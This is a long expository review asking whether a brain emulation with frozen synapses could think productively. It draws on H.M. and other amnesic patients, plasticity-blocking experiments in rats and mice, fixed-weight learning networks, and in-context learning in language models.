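The organiser of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* said davidad had compared an upload to patient H.M. (Henry Molaison). Molaison had epileptic seizures from the age of ten, and by adolescence they were severe and drugs did not control them. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, the surgeon William Scoville had been removing tissue from the inner part of one temporal lobe in patients with psychosis, and noticed that two women who also had epilepsy had fewer seizures afterwards. Recordings showed no single starting point for Molaison's seizures, so in 1953 Scoville operated on both sides of his brain.

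The operation removed the amygdala and the front two-thirds of the hippocampus on each side, along with some neighbouring tissue, according to *Cerebral localization of higher functions*. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports, however, that later scans showed about half of the main part of the hippocampus was still partly intact, though nobody ever established whether it worked, and that the outer cortex was essentially undamaged. Scoville had done similar operations on other patients, and *Neuroanatomical and psychological considerations in temporal lobe epilepsy* reports that their memory loss seemed to be worse the more of the hippocampus he had removed.

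The surgery reduced the seizures, but H.M. could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he had also lost some older memories, including the death of his favourite uncle three years earlier. His early memories seemed normal. He could keep something in mind for about 30 seconds according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, or for a few minutes according to *Memory, modelling and Marr*. The difference might depend on whether anything distracted him, since a person can remember a telephone number for a long time by repeating it.

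H.M. remained intelligent after his operation. His IQ was 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies, more than four decades after the operation. A score of 112 is higher than that of about four in five people. But intelligence tests consist of short, separate problems that can be solved without remembering the earlier ones, so we can't tell from his scores whether long thoughts need long-term plasticity.

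He scored normally on standard language tests, but in long interviews he had trouble understanding remarks that required him to form a new idea, though he coped with routine ones. He also found it very hard to see that a sentence could have two meanings. *Cognitive Neuroscience Methodologies Provide Insight into Medial Temporal Lobe Contributions to Perception* (Rubin, 2013) suggests that years of treatment for epilepsy may partly explain this second problem, because other people with amnesia resolved ambiguous phrases fairly well.

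H.M. could still learn some things. Brenda Milner, the psychologist who studied him after the operation, asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing it only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. Psychologists usually take this as evidence that the brain stores skills separately from facts. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that H.M. received spoken instructions every time, so he was always using knowledge of what to do. The operators of a frozen emulation could give it instructions each morning, but they couldn't give it the skill that H.M. gained through practice.

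### Why H.M. is an imperfect model

H.M.'s hippocampus was damaged, but his cortex could still change. A frozen emulation would have an intact hippocampus, but no synapse anywhere in its brain could change for long.

| Ability | H.M. | Frozen emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Using old knowledge and skills | Kept, apart from some memories of the years before surgery | Kept, apart from some memories of the time just before the scan |
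| Using the hippocampus to recall and recombine old memories | Damaged | Kept |
| Storing new facts and events | Almost entirely lost | Lost |
| Getting better at a skill through practice | Kept, at least for movements | Lost |
| Priming | Kept, judging by other people with similar damage | Lost, unless short-term plasticity is enough |

Priming means that someone responds more quickly or easily to something because she encountered it recently, even if she doesn't remember doing so. An amnesic person who has just read a rare word will recognise it faster the next time. The emulated researcher might have this advantage for a few seconds or minutes, while the temporary changes in her synapses lasted.

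The losses in the last two rows could add up. Rubin mentions earlier work in which people with amnesia learned, together with a partner, to use particular names for unfamiliar shapes, such as "the Viking ship". They didn't consistently put "the" in front of the names, as people do when they know that the other person shares the reference, but they did learn the names, which a frozen emulation couldn't do.

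However, the emulation would keep abilities that people with amnesia often lack. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* reviews studies in which patients with damage to the hippocampus described imaginary or future events. Their descriptions were more fragmented and less detailed than other people's. Race, Keane and Verfaellie (2011), in *Medial Temporal Lobe Damage Causes Deficits in Episodic Memory*, tested whether poor storytelling explained this and concluded that it did not. Sheldon and colleagues (2011) found a related weakness in people with temporal lobe epilepsy, who thought of fewer useful steps towards solving open-ended everyday problems. A researcher planning an experiment has to imagine how it might go wrong. H.M. would probably have been bad at this because of damage to his hippocampus, which the emulation would not have.

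H.M. could learn new skills that the emulation couldn't, so comparing the two could lead us to overestimate the emulation. We could also underestimate it, because it could imagine things that H.M. couldn't.

### Holding a thread for a minute

*Prose recall and amnesia* (Baddeley and Wilson, 2002) describes some severely amnesic patients who could repeat a short passage about as well as other people immediately after hearing it, but forgot nearly all of it after a delay. These patients tended to have high intelligence and good executive function, the ability to direct attention and organise one's thinking.

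The passage was too long for them to hold as a list of unrelated words, so they presumably combined the words into a few larger ideas and kept those active. An emulated scientist should be able to do this too, since it depends mainly on knowledge from before the scan. The result also counts against the strongest reading of Ericsson and Kintsch's theory of long-term working memory. Under that reading, from the first few sentences onward, understanding a text would depend on the kind of storage that amnesia destroys.

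The patients' performance after a delay is less encouraging. Rubin describes an experiment on how people with damage to the hippocampus use what they and a partner have just talked about. Each participant saw a grid of objects, two of which were identical, such as two giraffes. The experimenter referred to one of them and later mentioned "the giraffe" again, while a camera tracked which one the participant looked at. Healthy people looked mainly at the one already discussed. With no delay, the patients also mostly looked at the correct giraffe, though their eyes lingered on the other one. After about 40 seconds of doing something else, they looked at both equally.

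A researcher who stops in the middle of a proof to read a footnote faces the same kind of forty-second interruption. But it isn't clear that a frozen emulation would fail as the patients did. A healthy hippocampus might retain the information through continued firing or slower forms of short-term plasticity, both of which the emulation could have. If the hippocampus instead relies on quickly making lasting changes to its synapses, the emulation would fail too. The experiment shows that the hippocampus is needed, but not which mechanism it uses.

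### Ten minutes of creative thinking

Duff and colleagues (2013) ran a harder test in *Hippocampal amnesia disrupts creative thinking*. They gave a standard creativity test to five people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and to ten healthy people of similar age and education. The damage came from a lack of oxygen in three patients and a viral brain infection in the other two. The patients' average IQ was 95, but their average general memory score was 59, on a scale where 100 is normal.

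The verbal part had six tasks of five to ten minutes each. For example, participants listed as many improvements to a toy as they could, or the consequences of an impossible event such as clouds having strings attached. The drawing part had three ten-minute tasks in which participants turned lines and simple shapes into pictures. The test's publisher scored all the answers. Rubin, who worked on the study, gives the results in an early version of the paper.

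| Part of the test | Patients' average | Healthy participants' average | Patients' rank in the national sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 57.0 | 101.7 | 3rd percentile |
| Drawing | 74.6 | 101.8 | 13th percentile |

One patient thought of two uses for cardboard boxes: recycling them and building a fort. The healthy participant matched with that patient thought of 26, including a suit of armour. In one drawing task, participants had to build a picture around an oval. One healthy participant drew a golf course with Tiger Woods and his caddy, and another drew a giant tick carrying paying passengers over a city. One patient turned the oval into a bug, and another made it an egg with a chicken above it.

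This at first seems to count against the usefulness of frozen emulations, because people with ordinary intelligence did very badly at tasks that took ten minutes or less and used only familiar ideas. The same five patients also did worse than healthy people at puzzles that required finding one word that goes with three others, as "fire" goes with "fly", "man" and "place", even though the patients already knew all the words.

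But forgetting doesn't seem to have caused the problem. Participants could see the instructions, the materials and their earlier answers throughout the creativity test. Duff and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus helps people combine ideas while they think, as well as remember afterwards. Three of the patients were also unusually slow at listing words that began with a given letter, so part of the difference may come from a general difficulty in producing answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of those three had the highest creativity scores in the group.

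If the patients did badly because part of their hippocampus no longer worked, the result is only weak evidence against the emulation, whose hippocampus would still be firing. But the hippocampus might combine ideas through something like the fast potentiation that Fiebig and Lansner modelled, and an emulation without that potentiation might not think of a suit of armour either.

Damage to the hippocampus seems to impair more than lasting storage, because it causes problems even in experiments without any delay. Rubin describes one in which participants searched for the match to a circle made of three patterned slices. The target stayed in the middle of the screen, surrounded by similar circles. Judging by their eye movements, people with hippocampal damage lost track of what the target looked like unusually fast, although they could look back at it whenever they liked. Lasting storage should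 matter very little in such a task, so the hippocampus seems to contribute something from moment to moment. A frozen emulation would probably keep much of that contribution.

None of these tests lasted long enough to show whether people need long-term plasticity to reason for an afternoon. The patients' brains could also still change outside the damaged areas, so even an excellent result would not have shown that people can think without plasticity.

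### Experts with amnesia

The most relevant patient would be an accomplished scientist who tried to keep working after losing the ability to form new memories. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes the closest documented case, a PhD student labelled P01 who had a flu-like illness and then seizures. Doctors diagnosed brain inflammation, and scans showed abnormalities in both hippocampi but apparently not in nearby regions. When he was tested three years later, at age 24, his verbal IQ was 116 and his language, perception and executive function were normal, but he had already given up his degree because of his memory.

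His experience fits Byrnes's view that serious research depends on building new knowledge on top of new knowledge. A PhD takes years, and a student who forgets last month's results can hardly extend them. But P01 might also have given up for more ordinary reasons, such as trouble remembering what his supervisor had said, which papers he had read and where he had saved his data. An emulation would have operators to keep track of these things for it. It would also be a copy of somebody who had finished her training, whereas P01 became ill in the middle of his.

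Clive Wearing, a British conductor and keyboard player, could still read music, play the piano and conduct after a brain infection in 1985 left him with one of the most severe amnesias on record, though he could not remember doing so afterwards. Like the chess player who can see the board, Wearing had much of what he needed in front of him, because the score showed him what came next. He was also performing other people's works, using skills he had practised for decades.

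Together, the cases of P01 and Wearing fit the growth claim better than the long-thought claim. Wearing could use an elaborate skill for minutes at a time, and P01 could not complete several years of cumulative work. But two cases are very little evidence, and neither shows how well an amnesic expert would do on a new four-hour problem in a familiar field.

### Blocking synaptic change in rats

Researchers can interfere with plasticity more directly in animals than in people. After H.M.'s operation, scientists tried to reproduce his amnesia by damaging the hippocampus in monkeys and rats. *Memory, modelling and Marr* reports that these attempts largely failed because the animals went on learning. An animal may have more than one way to learn a task, and blocking one won't always show what the others can do.

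Later experiments targeted the chemistry of synaptic change. Morris and colleagues (1986) gave rats AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. These receptors respond strongly only when a signal arrives at a neuron that is already active, and in much of the hippocampus they start long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses. The rats had to swim in a pool of cloudy water and find a platform hidden just below the surface. They were bad at learning where it was, though they could still learn to tell two visible objects apart. This was influential evidence that the hippocampus needs synaptic change to learn places.

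Bannerman and colleagues (1995) then found that rats trained to navigate one pool before receiving AP5 learned the position of a platform in a second pool almost normally. The drug had apparently impaired untrained rats partly by disrupting their ability to learn how to do this kind of task at all. This seems to support the view that skills acquired before the scan may be enough, since the trained rats could apply an old skill to a new place.

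This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that a frozen emulation could do useful thinking, because the trained rats remembered where the second platform was from one swim to the next. Their brains must have stored its position, perhaps using synapses that don't depend on NMDA receptors or a part of the brain that the drug didn't reach. A frozen emulation would have neither option, so it might know exactly how to search the second pool and still have to start the search again on every swim.

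Besides stopping learning, drugs like AP5 can alter how an animal perceives and moves, because the NMDA receptors they block also carry some of the ordinary signals between neurons. A drugged rat that does badly may be unable to learn or unable to swim straight. Earlier training could help with either problem.

### Slow and fast learning in mice

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) reports the best experiment for separating the two claims. The experiment compares learning over weeks with adjustment over minutes, in the same task and the same part of the brain, the orbitofrontal cortex. This area lies just above the eyes in people and helps animals judge which choice is likely to bring a reward.

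A thirsty mouse sat in front of two spouts. On each trial, a light came on for two to two and a half seconds, a tone sounded, and the mouse licked the left or right spout. One spout might have a 60 per cent chance of holding a drop of water and the other a 10 per cent chance. After 60 to 80 trials the probabilities changed, usually making the other spout the better one, and the mouse could detect the change only from which spout had recently given water. Each block of trials lasted roughly ten minutes, including pauses.

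The mice therefore had two things to learn. Over weeks of training they learned how to play, which mostly meant giving more weight to recent rewards. Within each session they used that method to work out which spout was currently better. They never played perfectly. A drop stayed in its spout until the mouse took it, so even the 10 per cent spout became the better choice after about eight trials without a visit, but the mice didn't seem to exploit this.

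To block plasticity, the researchers used a virus to make neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex produce a protein called paAIP2. Under blue light, paAIP2 inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need to start long-term potentiation. It leaves earlier potentiation in place, so the neurons keep their existing connection strengths, which is close to what freezing would do. In slices of brain tissue, stimulation made dendritic spines grow in the dark but not under blue light.

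Optical fibres lit up the orbitofrontal cortex of the living mice for three seconds after every choice. The researchers did this in one experiment with mice that were still learning the task and in another with expert mice. They counted a mouse as expert only after at least 17 days of training, when its use of past rewards and choices had been stable for a week. In a third experiment, they left plasticity alone and used red light to switch on the region's inhibitory neurons, which briefly silenced its activity.

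| What the researchers blocked | When | Animals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | In all 30 training sessions | 5 mice with paAIP2 and 5 without | Similar for the first 5 days, then slower learning |
| Plasticity | In 10 sessions after training, alternating with 10 normal ones | 5 expert mice | No detectable change |
| Neural activity | In about 13% of trials after training | 6 expert mice | Recent rewards largely stopped influencing the next choice |

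In the third experiment, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex made expert mice fall back on a fixed preference for one side, and they mostly recovered within the next few trials. This rules out the possibility that blocking plasticity there made no difference in the second experiment because expert mice no longer used the region for this task. They needed the region to be active, but apparently didn't need CaMKII to keep changing its synapses.

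For this small skill, the results fit the growth claim well. Blocking plasticity slowed the weeks-long improvement but had no visible effect on how the mice used the skill once they had it. The skill was a way of learning, since the mice kept discovering which spout was better. A compiled skill can therefore include some ability to adjust to new information, so a frozen emulation may be less rigid than a machine that repeats old routines.

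The results are less informative about long thoughts. Sessions lasted about an hour, but the mice didn't have to remember anything for that long. Hattori and colleagues could describe the mice's choices using only the last five trials, which took about 45 seconds. Continued firing could hold a simple running estimate for 45 seconds. So could short-term plasticity, which Hattori and colleagues say they cannot exclude. That caveat limits their theory about how the brain works, but it isn't a problem for a frozen emulation that includes short-term plasticity.

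Other limits are more serious. The light reached only the orbitofrontal cortex, so the rest of the mouse's brain could still change. Other areas also take part in this kind of learning, and one of them might have stored the values of the two spouts instead. Even in the orbitofrontal cortex, the virus may have missed some neurons, and forms of plasticity that don't use CaMKII could continue. These gaps may be why the block only delayed learning in the first experiment. A complete block might have prevented it.

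The finding of no effect in the expert mice also comes from just five animals, so a small effect would be easy to miss. The mice had a normal session after every blocked one, which could have reversed any slow decline. A frozen emulation would have no normal sessions in which to recover, although it would return to its starting state whenever its operators reset it.

Hattori and colleagues dealt fairly well with the main problem of the rat experiments, that a drug may disturb thinking as well as learning. In brain slices, blue light did not change how neurons containing paAIP2 fired. In a living mouse, neurons fired normally after 30 days of treatment and still represented the values of the two choices. The recordings from living animals covered only one treated mouse and one comparison mouse, so they are reassuring but not conclusive.

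The task also suited a brain that could not change, because the mouse always had the same two spouts and only had to track which one was better. Similarly, a researcher who knows two methods for finding bugs in a program might notice during the morning that one is working better today. An emulation could probably do that, but its supporters also need it to cope when neither method works.

Researchers could test something closer to this by changing the rule after the mice had become experts. For example, they could make the better spout depend on the pitch of the tone, then compare mice with and without the block over the following days. If only growth needs long-term plasticity, the blocked mice should still do the old task well but learn the new one slowly. Testing the long-thought claim would require a task in which an expert mouse had to use something it had learned an hour earlier, with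 other trials in between and no cue to remind it.

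## Whether a network with fixed connections can learn

Mice that Hattori and colleagues had trained to expert level could still work out which spout was better while blue light blocked an enzyme that synapses need for one kind of lasting change. Decades earlier, Cotter and Conwell had proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* (1990) that a recurrent network, one whose neurons feed back into one another, can in principle approximate a learning algorithm without changing any of its connections. Their theorem covered most of the networks and learning algorithms then in use. As a demonstration, they took a network that learned by backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting connection strengths to reduce errors, and converted it into one with fixed strengths.

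The conversion is possible because a learning rule is just another calculation. A learning network has two sets of changing numbers, its activity a and its connection strengths w. A larger network can hold the second set in the activity of some extra neurons, m:

a(t+1) = f(I, a(t), m(t))

m(t+1) = m(t) + h(a(t), m(t))

These are the equations for a brain that learns, with m in place of w. The fixed connections of the larger network compute both f and h, so an observer who measured its synapses would see no change.

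Using neural activity in place of synaptic changes requires extra neurons. A human brain has more than 1,000 synapses per neuron. If each neuron's activity could represent the strength of one synapse, the whole brain could represent less than a thousandth of its synapses, with no neurons left for anything else. A frozen emulation could therefore learn something through its activity, but far less than a brain can learn through its synapses.

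### Two levers

Suppose an animal can press either of two levers, and one pays out more often than the other. A network can keep an estimate, V, of what each lever is worth, and update it whenever the animal presses that lever:

new V = 0.8 × old V + 0.2 × reward

The reward signal is 1 if pressing the lever produces a reward and 0 if it doesn't. In a network, the neuron that represents the estimate V would excite itself through a connection of strength 0.8 and receive the reward signal through one of strength 0.2. Other fixed connections would let only the estimate for the lever just pressed change, and would make the animal press whichever lever has the higher estimate.

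| Press | Lever | Did it pay? | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Left | Yes | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Left | No | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Right | Yes | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Right | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 5 | Right | No | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 6 | Right | Yes | 0.48 | 0.64 |

After six presses, the network is more likely to choose the right lever, although its connection strengths are still 0.8 and 0.2. If the levers' reward rates were swapped, it would start to favor the other lever after a few unrewarded presses.

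The network has to keep these estimates while the animal does something else, but real neurons leak charge. If the difference between the estimates faded by 1 per cent a second, 55 per cent would remain after a minute and less than 1 per cent after ten minutes. To keep half of it for four hours, the network would have to lose less than 0.005 per cent a second. Brains could avoid needing such precision by settling into one of a few stable patterns, such as "right is better", that keep refreshing themselves. But such a pattern doesn't record how much better the right lever is, or how sure the animal should be.

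The network also needs separate activity for each thing it tracks, so tracking a hundred levers means holding a hundred numbers. Someone who can hold about four unrelated items in mind would quickly reach her limit, unless her brain has other neurons that can keep a tally without her attention.

This network can learn only one kind of fact. Suppose the right lever gives a reward only if the animal has just pressed the left one. The network would keep averaging rewards and never learn the rule, because its activity doesn't represent which lever the animal pressed last. A network with more elaborate connections could learn it, but someone or something would have had to set up those connections beforehand.

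### Training a network to learn

Training can set a network's connections so that it can later learn while they stay fixed. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, showed a network examples from an unknown mathematical function. At each step it received a new pair of inputs and the correct answer for the previous pair, and had to predict the answer for the new one. After a while the function changed without warning. The training procedure penalised every wrong prediction, so it favoured connection strengths that let the network work out each new function quickly.

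In the hardest version, the functions were quadratics in two variables:

y = ax₁² + bx₂² + cx₁x₂ + dx₁ + ex₂ + f

The researchers chose the six coefficients at random and rescaled the results. Training took 25,000 passes through 128 of these functions, with up to 1,000 examples of each. The trained network could approximate a new quadratic after about 35 examples. Its typical error on unseen functions was about 4 per cent of the range of possible answers. Six exact examples are generally enough to determine a quadratic, so the network's procedure was far from perfect, but the researchers had not given it the general formula for a quadratic.

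Most of the networks that Hochreiter and colleagues tried on a simpler problem failed. Only long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, whose units can hold a value unchanged for as long as necessary, succeeded. They reasoned that the first example contains as much information about the function as the last, so a network must not let its record of early examples fade. Ordinary recurrent networks tend to let it fade. Neurons in a brain leak too, which makes them look more like the networks that failed. But *Dynamical learning of dynamics* gives some reason to think that networks of leaky neurons can learn with fixed connections. It describes models of biological networks, with leaky neurons, that learned to produce new patterns of activity after the researchers had fixed every connection, and then kept producing them without further guidance.

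These results support frozen emulations less strongly than they may seem to. During training, the networks' connections changed too slowly to help with any one function, so the networks could succeed only by learning in their activity. A human brain develops without that restriction. If synapses in the hippocampus can store something useful within seconds, as the experiments on place cells suggest, the brain has little need to do the same job in its activity as well. Cotter and Conwell proved that a suitable fixed network exists for each learning algorithm their theorem covers, but the operators of an emulation have to use the network they scanned, whether or not it is suitable.

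### The prefrontal cortex as a learner

One influential theory holds that part of the human brain does learn through changes in its neurons' activity. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) start from the standard account of dopamine, a chemical whose release seems to signal whether a reward was better or worse than expected. On that account, dopamine gradually adjusts synapses so that the animal repeats actions that were rewarded. The researchers propose that, over a long series of related tasks, these slow adjustments turn the prefrontal cortex and the regions it connects with into a second learning system that works much faster, through the changing activity of its neurons.

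They demonstrated this with an LSTM network and the two-lever problem. They trained the network on many pairs of levers, then fixed its connections and gave it new pairs. It tried both levers, gradually settled on the better one, and did about as well as standard algorithms designed for the problem. Another network, trained on pairs in which one lever was good whenever the other was bad, learned to use that fact and found the better lever sooner.

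The network also learned faster when the odds kept changing than when they were stable, as people do. Its connections had changed at a rate of 0.00005 during training, while the rates of learning through its activity were thousands of times higher. The activity of about 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable the odds were.

A harder test came from the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys. Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it, for six trials before replacing both. Monkeys learned the first pairs slowly, but with enough practice they needed only one trial to know which object to choose in the other five. Wang and colleagues' network learned to do the same with pictures it had never seen, again with its connections fixed. Only 14 of 50 copies reached top performance, though, so training doesn't reliably produce this ability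 even under favourable conditions.

The theory also offers another explanation for some experiments that seem to show synapses learning. When researchers block dopamine signals as one lever delivers a reward, animals come to like that lever less. Wang and colleagues reproduced this effect in a network with fixed connections, where the dopamine signal only carried information about the latest reward. So an animal's changed preference doesn't prove that its synapses changed, even though the obvious explanation is that the blocked dopamine would have strengthened some of them.

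All this evidence comes from simulations, and LSTM units hold information far better than single neurons do. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect needs only recurrent connections, and point to other models of the prefrontal cortex that lack LSTM units. But they say the network must receive information about recent actions and rewards, and its activity must hold that information long enough to be useful. A frozen emulation would receive this information if its simulated senses worked. Whether its activity held the information long enough would depend on the task.

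Recordings from rats fit the theory reasonably well. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, had four rats look for rewards in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. If a rat stayed in a patch, a port it had just visited became 80 per cent less likely to give a reward on the next visit. The port recovered only after the rat went to another patch. Early in training, prefrontal activity moved in opposite directions after rewarded and unrewarded visits. Once the rats had learned the rule, it moved towards leaving the patch in both cases, because even a rewarded visit left the port depleted. The activity also began to reset when a rat entered a new patch, before the rat had found out whether either port there would give a reward.

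So days of experience with the rule changed how the rats' brains responded to each new reward, as Wang and colleagues would predict. The study didn't measure synapses, and it can't show that the quick responses would have persisted if the synapses had been frozen. If they would have, an emulation of a rat late in training would still expect ports to run dry, while an emulation of a rat early in training would never learn to expect this.

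### Quick learning in the motor cortex

Movement offers a more direct check, because monkeys can correct their reaching within minutes while researchers record from the brain areas that control the movement. In *A Neural Population Mechanism for Rapid Learning* (2018), Perich, Gallego and Miller recorded hundreds of neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, and the primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles. In one task, a monkey moved a handle to steer a cursor to one of eight targets. The researchers then rotated the cursor's path by 30 degrees, and the monkey learned to compensate over tens of attempts.

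The researchers looked for changes in the connections between neurons by building models that used the activity of surrounding neurons to predict when each neuron would fire. If learning had substantially changed the connections, these predictions should have become less accurate. The predictions stayed accurate, even though the monkeys' planning activity had changed.

Planning activity in the premotor cortex can change without disturbing the motor cortex because some patterns cancel out. If one premotor neuron excites a cell in the motor cortex and another inhibits it equally, raising the activity of both by the same amount has no net effect on that cell. The premotor cortex could use such patterns to prepare a different movement, then send the new plan through the same connections as before. In *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022)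 likewise found that preparatory activity changed as monkeys learned to reach against a force that pushed their hands off course.

This is encouraging for a frozen emulation only if the new planning activity didn't depend on learning elsewhere in the brain, and it may well have. The cerebellum and the parietal cortex both help to correct movements, and synaptic changes in either could have altered the signals it sent to the premotor cortex. In a frozen emulation, those synapses would be fixed too.

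The models might also have missed small changes in the connections. In *Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning* (2022), Feulner, Perich and colleagues trained an artificial network with a premotor and a motor part to make the same reaches, then rotated its task by 30 degrees. When they let it learn only by changing connections within those two parts, an average change of 1 to 2 per cent was enough for it to adapt. The correlations between its neurons' activity hardly changed, so someone who saw only the activity could have concluded that the connections were stable. Adding random changes ten times as large didn't spoil the movements, because the learned changes, unlike the random ones, were concentrated in a few useful directions.

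A second version of the model, in which the learning happened upstream of the premotor cortex, fitted the monkeys' recordings slightly better. That version also relied on changed connections, so neither version shows a brain adapting without changing its connections.

Feulner and colleagues also describe an experiment in which monkeys steered a cursor with the activity of their motor cortex. The researchers changed how a computer translated that activity into movement. The monkeys mastered the new translation within minutes if they could succeed with their usual combinations of neural activity. If they had to produce unusual combinations, they could not master it in a single session and needed just over nine days of gradual training on average. This is similar to the difference between using familiar concepts in a new way and acquiring new ones, although steering a cursor is very different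 from understanding a subject like string theory.

The best evidence against fixed wiring comes from *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (Daie, Aitken and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained mice to move a water spout towards themselves by increasing the activity of one neuron, newly chosen each day. Within 40 trials, the mice had improved and the chosen neuron's response had roughly doubled. At the end of each day, the researchers used light to activate small groups of neurons and measured how others nearby responded. Pairs of neurons whose activity had become more closely related during learning also tended to influence each other more strongly than the day before. In the researchers' simulations, this happened when connections within the motor cortex changed but not when only its inputs did.

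The effect was statistically clear but small, with a correlation of about 0.06. The timing of the change is also uncertain, because each pair of measurements was a day apart and the mice learned within minutes. Some of the change could have come afterwards, as the brain stored what it had already learned. Daie and colleagues didn't block the change to see whether the mice could learn without it. Given their result, we can't safely assume that the cortex stays fixed during quick learning, but the results from Hattori's mice are still better evidence on whether an animal needs the change.

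### Language models

Language models are very capable networks whose connections, called weights, normally stay fixed in use. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. If a user defines three invented words, the model can use them correctly in its next sentence. Models can also pick up patterns from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning without training* that models can do this even when their training included nothing like those patterns.

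Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, much as an olympiad contestant uses scratch paper. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a long argument can pass through the network's layers thousands of times. This partly overcomes the limit Byrnes pointed out, that a model has a limited number of layers to produce each word.

GPT-4 could not solve olympiad problems in 2023, but newer models reached gold-medal scores in 2025, and developers now report results on open problems. Models can also now do much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes. By May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours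 or more, about the longest that its tasks can reliably measure. A model may finish a day's work in minutes, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a fixed network has kept a train of thought going for 16 hours.

A long time horizon doesn't show that a model can do original research. The model might have the skills for each part of a project and still produce work an expert would reject, because it has poor judgement or can't learn from what it finds along the way.

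Even so, the olympiad scores and time horizons show that some networks with fixed connections can do work that takes people hours. A brain with fixed connections might not be able to, because language models have a kind of memory that brains lack.

### What a transformer remembers

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. For every earlier token in its input, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, which holds the content. To produce the next token, the model uses an operation called attention. It forms a query q, compares it with every stored key, and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best.

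Some researchers regard the record as a set of fast-changing weights. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) make the case in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. In a simplified form of attention, the weight given to each value is just the product of its key and the query, and the sum can be rearranged:

output = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

The part in brackets is a grid of numbers that acts on the query exactly as a layer of connections would. Each new token adds vkᵀ to the grid, so the connection from input j to output i grows by vᵢkⱼ. This resembles a classic rule for synapses, in which a connection strengthens when the cells on both sides are active together. For ordinary attention, the rearrangement is not exact, and the model has to keep the whole list of keys and values.

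If this comparison is right, a language model in use is like a brain with fixed long-term synapses and a very large supply of temporary ones that don't fade, so it is less like a frozen emulation than its fixed weights suggest. The closest thing to these temporary synapses in a real brain is the fast potentiation that Fiebig and Lansner modelled. Facilitation could not link a key to a value, because it depends only on the sending cell. An emulation without fast potentiation might therefore be much worse than a language model at learning three invented words. An emulation with it would lose the link once the potentiation faded, unless something refreshed it.

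Dherin and colleagues offer a different comparison. They show that when attention passes its output to the next layer, the effect of the context is the same as if it had changed that layer's weights. A single connection shows how this can be. If a connection of strength 2 receives an input of 3, its output is 6. If the context raises the input to 4, the output is 8, which is also what a connection of strength 2⅔ would have produced from the original input. For a whole layer with weights W, an original input a and a change Δ due to the context, the equivalent change in the weights is:

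ΔW = (WΔ)aᵀ / |a|²

This equivalence is less helpful for the question about brains. The required weight change depends on the input a, so it differs for every token, and no lasting set of new weights exists. Similar algebra would apply to a frozen emulation, since one can describe any change in a neuron's input as a change in its synapses. The important question is how long the network can keep the information that changed the input.

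The transformer has a great advantage here. Its record can hold hundreds of pages, and it can consult all of them for each word it writes. An emulation could have a written transcript of everything it had thought aloud, but it would have to reread the transcript to use it. At 250 words a minute, rereading 300 pages of 300 words would take six hours of its own time, and by the last page it would have lost most of the first from its working memory. Searching the transcript would be quicker, but the emulation would have to remember what to search for.

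Even so, a transformer loses its record of a conversation when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the condition H.M. had. Models store vast knowledge in their weights and have a large temporary memory in their context, but nothing moves information from the context into the weights. A frozen emulation would also be unable to move information from temporary to long-term memory, and its temporary memory would be far smaller.

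### Whether context can replace learning

Byrnes thinks that real understanding has to be in the weights, so he does not think a larger temporary memory would solve the problem. In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a reader suggested that a model could leave itself notes, such as where to look first the next time it encounters a certain kind of bug. Byrnes replied that a model can do anything this way in a trivial sense, because it could follow written instructions for simulating any computer program without understanding what the program does.

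This is also his best answer to Cotter and Conwell's theorem. A fixed network can in principle carry out a wide range of learning algorithms, as can a patient clerk with enough paper. But both the clerk and an emulation would take far too long to learn string theory that way.

Byrnes expects a model to fail if its context contains many concepts that depend on one another and never appeared in its training. Researchers could test this with a textbook on an invented branch of mathematics, where the tenth chapter makes sense only to someone fluent in the first nine. They could give one copy of a model the textbook in its context, train another copy on the textbook and its exercises, and compare how well the two solve new problems. A few invented words wouldn't be a fair test, because the model can define each one in terms of things it already knows.

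Existing tests cover only part of what learning a subject requires. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether a system can do more than repeat new information. The system has to give up outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old knowledge, and use a fact without being told it is relevant. These abilities are good signs of understanding, but a system could show all of them with separate facts and still fail at a subject whose ideas build on one another.

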